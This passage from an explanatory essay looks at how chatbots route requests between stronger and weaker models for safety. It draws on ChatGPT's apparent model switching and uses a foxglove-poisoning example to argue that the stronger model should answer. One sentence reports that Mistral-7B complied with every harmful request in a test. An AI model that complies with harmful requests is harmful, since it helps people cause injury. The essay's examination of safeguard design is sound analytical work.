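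A weaker model is safer only if it lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it. Mistral-7B was far weaker than GPT-4o but complied with every harmful request in Kassem and colleagues' test. Opus is a more reasonable fallback because it has its own safeguards and can block a request that Fable has passed to it. The best model for a distressed user may also not be the one with the highest general scores, since the benchmarks in the previous section ranked models differently for usefulness and for safety.

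ChatGPT may have routed messages in both directions at once. Besides the stricter model for emotional messages, users identified a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to take over when a message might be asking for something illegal. The "mini" in its name suggests a smaller model, but OpenAI's reasons for using it are unclear.

Some requests would trigger both kinds of rule. For example, a parent whose child has just eaten foxglove leaves is frightened and is asking about a poison. A router that detects distress would send the request to the most careful model available, while one that detects toxicology questions might send it to a weaker one. The stronger model should reply, because the danger is a wrong answer, not the information itself, which any poison centre gives out freely.
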